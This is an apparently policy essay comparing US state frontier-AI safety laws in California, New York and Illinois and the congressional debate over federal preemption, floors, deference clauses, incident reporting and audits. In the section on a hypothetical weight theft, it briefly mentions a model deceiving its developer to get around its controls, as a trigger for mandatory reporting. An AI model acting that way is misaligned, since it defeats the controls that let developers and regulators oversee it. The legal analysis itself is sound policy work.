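*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compares the three main frontier bills that followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in California, New York and Michigan. All three concentrated on transparency and left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including its liability for developers. Beyond that, the states tried different rules. California's bill protected whistleblowers and gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York's gave them 72 hours and barred the release of models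 that posed an unreasonable risk. Michigan's bill, by the Republican Sarah Lightner, required an annual outside audit, and Illinois later enacted a similar requirement.

In this period, the states learned much more from one another about which rules could pass than about which rules make anyone safer. Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge SB 53, which had then been in force for about a month. Catastrophes are also rare, so no state is likely to build a record of prevented disasters that Congress could compare with another state's. And since the same few developers must follow all the state laws at once, it will be hard to credit any improvement to any one law.

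The states can still answer narrower questions, such as whether outside experts learn anything useful from published safety frameworks and whether a company can give an accurate account of an incident within 72 hours. Congress would write a better law if it had those answers.

### State law as leverage on Congress

Companies that dislike answering to several states want preemption, and only Congress can give it to them. While the state laws stand, Congress can offer preemption in return for federal duties. If Congress grants preemption first, a company that would prefer no duties has nothing left to bargain for and can oppose every later bill. Alvarez argues that technology companies have already opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them the uniform rules they said they wanted.

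Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shows how the bargaining can work. In 2025 she negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium, then turned against it. Until Congress passed laws on children's safety and privacy online, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The administration had earlier sought preemption without offering anything in return. By June 2026 Blackburn was leading talks with the White House on a package that would preempt some state AI laws. In exchange, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, the White House would support bills on children's safety online and on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people.

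Other offers, such as OpenAI's June proposal, have dealt more directly with frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The moratorium that the Senate had rejected fourteen months earlier contained no safety duties.

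State laws probably helped bring about these offers, but the models also became much more capable during those months, which is the reason OpenAI gives for changing its position. None of the offers has become law. Blackburn's talks also show that Congress can use the leverage for something else. A deal that exchanged California's frontier law for protections against deepfakes might help children and musicians but leave no binding rules on catastrophic risk.

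Alvarez gives an older example of state-level conflict prompting Congress to act. In the 1990s, courts disagreed about when online platforms were liable for their users' posts, and the confusion helped produce Section 230. But that law largely favoured the platforms, so state-level pressure can lead Congress to act without ensuring that the result protects the public.

The usual answer to complaints about a patchwork of state laws is that the laws are similar, but that similarity also somewhat weakens the states' leverage. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she praised it for creating "a unified benchmark" with California, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The more closely the state laws match, the less it costs a company to comply with them, and the less it will concede to have them replaced. The company then keeps negotiating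 because another state might pass something stricter.

The industry can apply pressure too. By April 2026 a pro-AI campaign committee had spent $2.3 million against Bores, who was running for Congress and said that technology companies wanted to make an example of him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, with 35 percent to the winner's 39 when most votes had been counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Wiener won with more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a group that receives substantial funding from Anthropic. Alvarez calls the push for preemption industry-driven, which is fair for most of the industry, but at least one leading developer has helped fund the other side.

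### The conservative case for state authority

In March 2026, 51 Republican state legislators wrote to President Trump asking him to stop trying to block state AI laws. In their letter, also published by ARI (2026), they praise his AI policy and offer to help make state rules more consistent. They also appeal to the long-held conservative principle that states have real power of their own and may use it in ways Washington dislikes. They argue that state legislatures are close to the parents and communities who bring them complaints, and that respect for federalism strengthens national leadership.

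The immediate cause was a bill by Fiefia that would have required large AI companies to assess catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. A Utah House committee approved it unanimously, but it died after the White House sent a memo on 12 February calling it "unfixable". The bill's sponsor in the state senate said that the White House had raised national-security concerns, but did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). Fiefia told a group of Republican activists that defending states' rights matters even more when their own party holds the White House.

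Conservatives disagree about how far the case for state action extends. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, says that "regulation should be left to the states", but he objected to companies selling sexualised chatbots to children in Utah and seemed willing to leave alone those developing models in competition with China. Daniel McCay, a Republican state senator, was glad that Fiefia's bill failed, because he thought it would have driven AI companies out of Utah.

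Cox's distinction points to a difficulty for Republicans who want rules for frontier AI. Federalism is a good reason for Utah to protect Utahns from a product sold in Utah, but a weaker one for California to decide how a company must assess a model that Utahns will also use. These Republicans need a further argument, usually that Congress has not acted.

They have also had little success in passing such rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that frontier bills in Tennessee, Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or shrank under pressure from the administration, though it let some bills on children's chatbots proceed. Missouri lawmakers considering a broad AI liability bill faced the possible loss of $900 million in federal broadband money. Only states under Democratic control have enacted frontier laws so far. Republican state officials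 have had more influence in resisting preemption, because a Republican Congress finds their objections much harder to dismiss than Wiener's.

### Expertise, consent and the threat to leave

Few states employ people who can test a frontier model, and none can demand the classified evidence that federal agencies hold. Scott Wiener replies that SB 53 makes companies publish their safety protocols, and then "the public and experts and everyone else gets to grade it", so the law doesn't depend on the state to do the grading. This is a good defence of a disclosure law, as long as the documents contain enough information to grade. Wiener concedes that disclosure has limits, and his campaign's *AI That Benefits Everyone* proposes a federal body that could read what companies redact from their public documents, along with minimum safety standards that independent inspectors would check. He would have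 states start the work and the federal government do the parts they cannot.

Thierer argues that Texans should not have to live under rules that Californians made without their consent. One reply is that without any law, Texans live under rules that developers, whom they do not elect, write for themselves. Another is that Texans do elect members of Congress, who could override California's law at any time. Neither reply is complete. Congress finds it hard to pass anything, so its failure to override the law is poor evidence that Texans consent. Alvarez herself warns against reading the 99–1 vote as a defence of state power, and attributes it to bad drafting and the Senate's budget rules. But Thierer's objection does suggest a sensible limit on state laws. A state has a better claim to make a company disclose what it is doing, which also informs people elsewhere, than to decide for the whole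 country which models may exist.

A developer could also respond to a state law by withholding its product. Trade groups raised this possibility in a letter against the RAISE Act, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Bores answered in TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* that companies had no economic reason to leave the third-largest state economy, though he allowed for some "political pettiness". The same article says that strict rules had largely led companies to hold products back in Europe, so the threat has precedent. It is most credible against a small state with an expensive rule and weak against a large state that mainly requires documents. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, responded to California's SB 53 by publishing compliance frameworks. Vermont or Utah would have less reason to expect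 companies to stay, unless it copied a law that the companies already followed elsewhere.

### Until Congress acts, or for good

Some defenders of state law, most clearly Weiser, regard it as a stopgap. He acknowledges that differing state laws create a patchwork with "unnecessary and burdensome costs" and criticises Colorado's own AI law as an example. In most areas he would let a "robust and protective" federal law preempt the states, provided that state attorneys general could enforce it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, would also like strong federal legislation and wants to preserve the states' powers until it exists. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told a conference that he was open to preemption but said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes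 AI Talks* (2025).

The California and New York laws each include a deference clause that allows the state to accept a federal standard as equivalent to its own (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The clause does not require either state to do so.

Others defend state authority whatever Congress does. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said in a statement that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). She co-led a letter to Congress from 36 attorneys general with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire. The letter was more conciliatory and asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules. In *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, the AI Now Institute raises concerns about power as well as delay, arguing that AI strengthens employers and landlords against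 workers and tenants, and that companies should answer to the communities affected.

Wiener's position is closer to James's than to Weiser's. He thinks SB 53 would make a "good national standard", but not the only one. Weiser might well accept a federal law that copied SB 53 word for word, let state attorneys general enforce it and barred states from adding to it. Wiener probably would not, because California could no longer change its rules when the models changed.

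## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

Congress could set minimum duties for every frontier developer and let any state require more. On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which follows this model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy says that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the text. On the same day Representative Trahan, who had proposed a ceiling in July, published a summary of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand.

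A year earlier, Alvarez's report for the Center for American Progress (2025) had already urged Congress to set "a strong federal floor of protections", including bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, and to preserve the states' authority. A floor is only one of several ways for the federal government and the states to share responsibility for regulating AI.

### Who does what

| Arrangement | What the federal government does | What the states do |
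|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Sets minimum duties for all frontier developers | Keep or pass stricter laws, and enforce them |
| Shared enforcement | Writes the rules and penalises violations | Let their attorneys general sue under the federal rules |
| Deference | Adopts a standard of its own | Decide whether it is equivalent to their law and, if so, accept compliance with it |
| Shared incident reports | Receives reports and passes them on | Use the same reports instead of demanding separate ones |
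| Matching state laws | Nothing at first, though Congress may later adopt the common text | Copy one another's requirements |

Some of these arrangements are compatible with a federal ceiling. Trahan's July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred new state duties but shared enforcement with the states. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the US attorney general and "opted-in State Attorneys General" could have sought penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

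State enforcement is useful if federal officials lose interest. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), which analyses Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. His department would run much of the scheme, but a state attorney general could still sue a developer that ignored the law. She could enforce only the duties Congress had written, however, so shared enforcement does little for a state that finds those duties too weak.

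Two developers proposed versions of the deference clause in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that states pass narrow disclosure rules that would defer to a later federal framework, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. OpenAI went further, PYMNTS reports, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A negotiated agreement may omit some of a state statute's requirements, so the clause's effect depends heavily on who judges equivalence and how strictly.

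Shared incident reports are the least controversial arrangement. A developer whose model weights were stolen would file one report that went to both federal and state officials, as the June draft proposed. The developer would still have to meet the shortest deadline that applied to it.

The states have already copied a good deal from one another. Bullock finds the transparency provisions of the New York and Illinois laws substantially identical to California's, and says the June draft took some provisions almost verbatim from the California law. Laws with identical wording can still be applied differently. Tokmakov (2026), in *The State AI Law War*, points out that even if all fifty states aligned their statutes, fifty attorneys general would enforce them. One might sue over a thin safety framework that another would accept, and courts in two states might read the same sentence differently.

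### Trahan's move from a ceiling to a floor

In their June Bloomberg Government op-ed, Trahan and Obernolte acknowledged that many state efforts reflected "serious work", but they still proposed the three-year preemption. Trahan's office defended the loss of some state rules in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). California's law on disclosing training data, for example, applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies, while the draft would have limited such duties to frontier developers.

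The July bill was narrower, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Capitol Releases says the sponsors had reworked the draft over seven weeks of discussions with interested groups. But they also dropped the three-year limit, and Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that preemption with no expiry date would restrict the states permanently.

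In Trahan's November summary, the same clause becomes "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reports. She does not appear to have explained the change publicly, but she had been under pressure over preemption for months. Roll Call reported in June that the issue had already brought her "significant pushback". Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that the group surveyed voters in the two sponsors' districts and found that 63 percent of Trahan's constituents and 56 percent of Obernolte's opposed efforts to weaken their states' AI laws. An opponent of the bill paid for the survey, and few people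 favour "weakening" a safety law, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would judge a strong federal replacement. Trahan's critics could still use them against her in her district.

When Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed the July bill, Trahan called its support critical to broadening the bill's coalition.

The November election probably explains the timing better than the criticism does, since Trahan had heard most of the criticism by July and still kept a ceiling then. Bullock describes broad preemption as Trahan's concession to Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the hacking ability of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April. Republicans controlled the House at the time, and preemption was a way to win their votes. Democrats then won the House, and Trahan published her new summary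 about two weeks later. She now has less need to offer preemption to pass a bill there, though she would still need the president's signature. The change also removes what Obernolte wanted most from the bargain.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Of the leading developers, Anthropic comes closest to this position, but it does not insist that federal law be only a minimum. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) says that even if Congress passed a law as strong as the company's own proposal, preemption should cover only functions that Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators or closely related reporting. It also says that courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and that following the federal rules would not give a developer immunity from claims under state law.

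A strong enough federal law could therefore become a ceiling on testing requirements while leaving states free to regulate almost everything else. If Congress passed a weak law or none, states would keep their full authority.

Anthropic also supports increasingly strict state laws. Tokmakov, a California lawyer drawing on Politico's reporting, calls this strategy a ratchet. After endorsing California's SB 53 in 2025, the company backed stronger bills in New York and Illinois. By July 2026 it was supporting a Massachusetts proposal to make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore," Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local policy, told Politico. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A company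 loses little when the law requires what it already does, and it gains if competitors have to spend more to catch up. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't make the rules worse.

OpenAI's "reverse federalism" depends on states limiting their laws to roughly the same requirements. Lehane warns that the country otherwise risks "policy creep" and a patchwork, though he accepts that state laws "will not all be identical". According to Tokmakov, OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's bill with California's instead of exceeding it. Lehane would let states keep experimenting in other areas, such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

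Both companies backed the Illinois law, so for now their strategies can lead them to support the same bill. They would take different positions if Congress made audits compulsory and a fourth state then proposed a law stricter than Illinois's.

### What a floor protects against

A federal floor would keep state laws such as SB 53 in force while federal officials wrote their rules. Preemption could take effect at once, leaving a gap if state laws ended long before the federal system was working. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised this problem in its annotated copy of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law. The proposal relies on testing methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop. Congress could also avoid the gap with a ceiling, by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in operation.

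A floor also lets states correct a federal law that turns out to be too weak. Bullock sees the current state laws as a foundation for later ones. As models become more capable and their risks harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. The June draft would have blocked many of the laws he expects in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He fears that broad preemption would lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework.

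But Bullock would also accept some preemption. He calls it "a very reasonable compromise" to exchange state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for robust federal rules on the same subjects. He objects mainly to preemption of state rules on other subjects, such as children's safety, where the federal bill offers nothing in return. The July bill came much closer to the compromise he describes, but it had no expiry date, so his fear of a law that Congress cannot update still applies.

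A federal floor poses a practical difficulty because someone must decide which state laws exceed it. A state law with a shorter reporting deadline clearly does. A harder case would be a state law requiring developers to publish test results that federal law lets them withhold for security reasons. Supporters would call it more protective because outside experts could check the results, while developers would say it reduced protection because attackers could read them too. Courts would have to settle such disputes unless Congress named an official to do so.

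### The patchwork objection

Supporters of a ceiling object that a floor adds another set of rules on top of the ones companies already have. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill for setting "clear, uniform" standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. Trahan's revision would remove that guarantee of uniformity.

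Defenders of a federal minimum can reply that most states would not exceed it. Many legislators say they acted only because Congress had not, and a federal law would remove that reason. The record so far partly supports this reply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while moderate ones became law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. New York legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

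Illinois then required outside audits, and Massachusetts began to consider its own evaluators. Tokmakov observes that state law had gone from self-reporting to independent audits in about ten months, and he concludes that the patchwork is permanent whichever company's strategy prevails. That conclusion is too confident, since 47 states have no frontier safety law, but the few states that have legislated have not all adopted the same requirements.

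The number of states that stop at the federal minimum is also a poor guide to the burden on developers. If 47 states accepted the minimum and California, New York and Illinois each went further, developers would have to follow three additional sets of rules, far fewer than fifty. But the objection that Californians decide how a company trains a model for Texans would be as strong as before, because one large state's rules are enough to change a model sold everywhere.

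How high Congress sets the federal floor would probably matter more than whether it calls the law a floor. If federal law already required published frameworks, prompt incident reports and independent audits, a state would need a new kind of requirement to exceed it, and would have to convince its legislators that the requirement was worth a fight with the industry. If federal law required only published documents, other states would have an obvious model in Illinois's audits.

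Evidence from the first few years of a federal floor could settle much of this. Researchers would need to count the large states that added duties for frontier developers and check whether a developer could meet those duties with the documents and tests it had already prepared for the federal government. They would also need the developer's actual compliance costs in each state. The 2027 legislative sessions and the outcome of the Massachusetts proposal will give an early indication. Experience with federal floors in other fields can also help, although most of those fields have more companies to regulate.

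About $561 billion of CCIA's $600 billion estimate is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it does not show what a stricter frontier law in one or two states would cost a handful of developers.

### The fear of a weak floor

Some advocates of stronger regulation worry that a weak federal law would do more harm than none. In *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*, the AI Now Institute warns against weak standards that "effectively function as a moratorium". Its warning is mainly about federal laws that preempt state ones, which a floor would not do, but a weak floor could still discourage states from acting. Members of Congress could say they had dealt with the problem, and lobbyists could tell state legislators that Washington was already handling it. Governor Newsom cited the lack of a federal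 framework when he signed SB 53, and once Congress had acted, a governor would have one fewer reason to sign a stricter bill.

This worry assumes that states would stop at the federal minimum. Defenders of a floor predict the same thing when they answer the patchwork objection, so they cannot use the prediction to reassure companies without giving safety groups some cause for concern. If states do stop there, companies will face few additional rules, but the quality of the federal law will matter a great deal because states will add little to it. If states keep strengthening the rules instead, companies will have reason to complain.

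Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the July bill for leaving the first decision to release a dangerous model with the developer, although the government could have halted its use afterwards. If the bill's preemption covered rules on release, a federal ceiling would have stopped states from imposing stricter ones. A federal floor would let a state try, but it would still need the votes, and Bullock doubts that state governments have the capacity to run complex regulatory programmes for companies based elsewhere.

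Bullock gives the best argument for accepting an imperfect federal law, provided that its preemption is narrow. Even if the Commerce Department enforced the law badly at first, officials would already have powers to use once a serious incident or stronger evidence of danger made them willing to act. Regulators also need years to build expertise, and they cannot start until Congress gives them the job. A federal minimum would let that work begin without suspending any state law that protects people more, and Congress could still offer preemption later in return for stronger duties.

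## How much the state laws differ

So far, California, New York and Illinois have statutes that apply to developers of frontier models, and law firms describe these laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in all three. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as adding to "an emerging patchwork". The first description fits most of the statutes' requirements, but the second could become more accurate if states keep adding duties.

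### One template in three states

New York and Illinois copied definitions almost word for word from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same computing threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk as California's bill. All three count the computing used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training.

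| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
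| Published safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Confidential summary of risks from the company's own use of its models (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
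| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Annual outside audit (large developers) | No | No | From 2028 |
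| Registration (large developers) | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Each state's law requires the safety framework to cover the same ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. None of the laws sets a standard that these practices must meet. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that developers only have to describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

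But a large developer must then follow what it has published or face a penalty, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise little. New York's law slightly counters this by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy all three states.

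A developer can also use one transparency report in all three states. The report gives basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers already publish a document about a new model's abilities and tests, called a system card, and all three states accept it as the report if it contains this information. Illinois requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

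New York's law originally differed more from California's. On 27 March 2026 Governor Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the text passed in 2025 with one based on SB 53, dropping the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Comparisons from before the amendment, such as CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), are therefore out of date on New York's law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges the new alignment but calls parts of the law, such as the 72-hour deadline, "a marked departure" from California's.

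### A theft on 1 February 2027

Suppose a large developer that operates in all three states discovers on 1 February 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. As far as the developer knows, nobody has been hurt. It does not have to report the theft to any of the three states.

All three laws treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule has the same limit, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents. A theft that caused no death or injury would still be reportable if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An ordinary theft by a rival company or a foreign government would not meet these conditions.

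If the developer also knows at 9 a.m. that day that the thieves have used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient has died as a result, it must report to the following offices.

| Deadline | Recipient | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. on 2 February, if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent | The police or another suitable authority | All three |
| 9 a.m. on 4 February | The new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
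| 9 a.m. on 4 February | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Illinois attorney general | SB 315 |
| 16 February | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

One procedure can meet all these deadlines. Each state's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. However, the deadlines run from slightly different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York's law mentions both that moment and the developer's own determination.

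A developer that starts counting when it first reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and sends the same report to all four state offices within 72 hours, will comply everywhere. It gives up the 12 extra days that California allows, but it can file an amended report once it knows more. The laws do differ on the deadline, but the difference is small for a company with a competent security team.

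The number of recipients matters more if the developer fails to comply. A large developer that failed to report at all could owe up to $1 million in each of the three states for a first violation, or up to $3 million in total. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

States could also simplify reporting by sharing the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. New York's law fits this plan because it lets the state pass incident reports to "other governmental entities". The California and Illinois laws permit sharing with the federal government and state agencies but don't name other states. New York might therefore be able to share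 more reports than it receives from other states, and a developer would still have to file in each state.

### How the same gap reached three laws

SB 1047 treated any theft of model weights as reportable, whether or not it caused harm. SB 53 is narrower. According to the California committee's analysis from September 2025, its sponsors responded to opposition by limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same changes removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

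The original RAISE Act defined reportable incidents more broadly. Under it, developers would have had to report events such as unauthorised access to a model's weights if they suggested a danger of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. New York then adopted California's definition, and Illinois copied it. Aligning the laws made compliance easier but spread a weak definition to two more states. The federal draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

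The condition is also hard to apply. A company can monitor customers who use a model through its own service, but thieves would run a stolen copy on their own computers. The developer might never learn that its model had contributed to an injury, and if it did, it would be too late for officials to warn likely targets.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's strategy as starting with transparency and building the evidence needed for later regulation. But a rule that excludes most thefts without known victims will produce little evidence about near misses. California's emergency office must begin publishing annual, anonymised summaries of incidents in January 2027. If the first summaries include very few incidents, that will be weak evidence that outsiders rarely get hold of frontier models.

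Officials might still learn of the theft in other ways. If the developer's published framework promised to notify the government of stolen weights, breaking that promise would violate the law in California and New York, though Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. All three states also prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and misleading the public about the theft might violate that rule. An employee who believed that the company's conduct had created a specific and substantial danger to the public could also tell the authorities. California and Illinois protect safety staff who do this from retaliation, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

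### Where the laws really diverge

The largest difference is Illinois's audit requirement. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor with access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

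The auditor mainly decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority. It does not have to judge whether the model is safe or the framework adequate, so a developer that carefully follows a modest framework could pass.

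Davis Wright Tremaine lists two more distinctive features of the Illinois law, its internal process for whistleblowers and its ban on local regulation of frontier models. California's law has close equivalents of both. It already required large developers to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously and to give staff who do so monthly updates. It also blocks cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Many politicians in both states oppose similar limits when Congress proposes them for the states.

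New York and Illinois both require large developers to register, though supporters and critics often describe registration as peculiar to New York. In both states a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing. The filing identifies the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of at least 50 percent. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty.

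The filing resembles a licence, since a company needs it to operate, but neither law lets officials reject it because they consider a model dangerous. Filing is mostly clerical work for the company. New York has already opened registration, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

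New York's power to write further rules could eventually matter more than any of these differences. The law says its AI office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as further information after an incident, if that would promote safety and transparency. SB 53 gives California's officials no similar general power. The state's technology department can only recommend changes to the main definitions, which the legislature would have to adopt. If New York's office decided that developers should report every theft of weights, it could try to require this without a new statute, though a developer might argue in court that the legislature had deliberately limited reports to thefts that cause injury.

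### How a state can accept a federal rule

All three laws contain a deference clause, but the clauses differ in how much they cover and how hard they are to use.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow in place of SB 53's incident-reporting section. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, but it need not require reports to California. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, the state treats it as complying with the incident-reporting section for as long as it follows that standard. The developer must still publish its framework and transparency reports under state law. If the federal standard weakens, the office must withdraw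 the designation.

A federal guidance document can satisfy the clause without an act of Congress. If CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, published suitable guidance on incident reports, California could accept it even if it was nonbinding. A developer that chose this route would then be legally bound, because failing to meet the designated federal standard violates SB 53. The clause covers only federal documents. California did not adopt OpenAI's 2025 suggestion that signing the European Union's code of practice should also count.

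New York's version is almost the same, but the state still receives incident reports. A developer that follows the federal rule instead of New York's procedure must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal officials.

Illinois's clause on federal standards can excuse a developer from more than California's or New York's can: the whole Act, including the framework and the audit. But the federal standard must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. The Illinois agency "shall" designate standards that qualify, while officials in California and New York may decline to.

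The clauses could produce different results for the same federal rule. California could accept a rule with a 15-day deadline and no audits. New York probably could not, because 15 days is five times as long as its 72-hour deadline and hard to call equivalent. Illinois would object to the deadline for the same reason, and also to the lack of audits. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline and serious annual audits could qualify in all three states, and developers could then use one federal system for incident reports without Congress preempting any state law. They would still have to publish the documents that California and New York require.

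### What compliance costs

The trade group CCIA's $600 billion estimate assumes a ten-year pause on state AI laws of every kind, so it does not measure the cost of these three laws. Almost all of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, not savings on compliance.

Its method is especially poorly suited to the frontier laws. A state rule on hiring software might well make employers hesitate to buy the software. But SB 53 places no duties on an employer, hospital or bank that uses a frontier model, so it could slow adoption only indirectly, by delaying new models or making them more expensive.

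A better estimate of compliance costs would start with what developers did before the laws existed. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the added cost of SB 53 comes mainly from completing the documents, following them consistently and preparing confidential reports. The patchwork adds only the further cost of complying in New York and Illinois, mainly for extra filings, two registrations and the Illinois audit.

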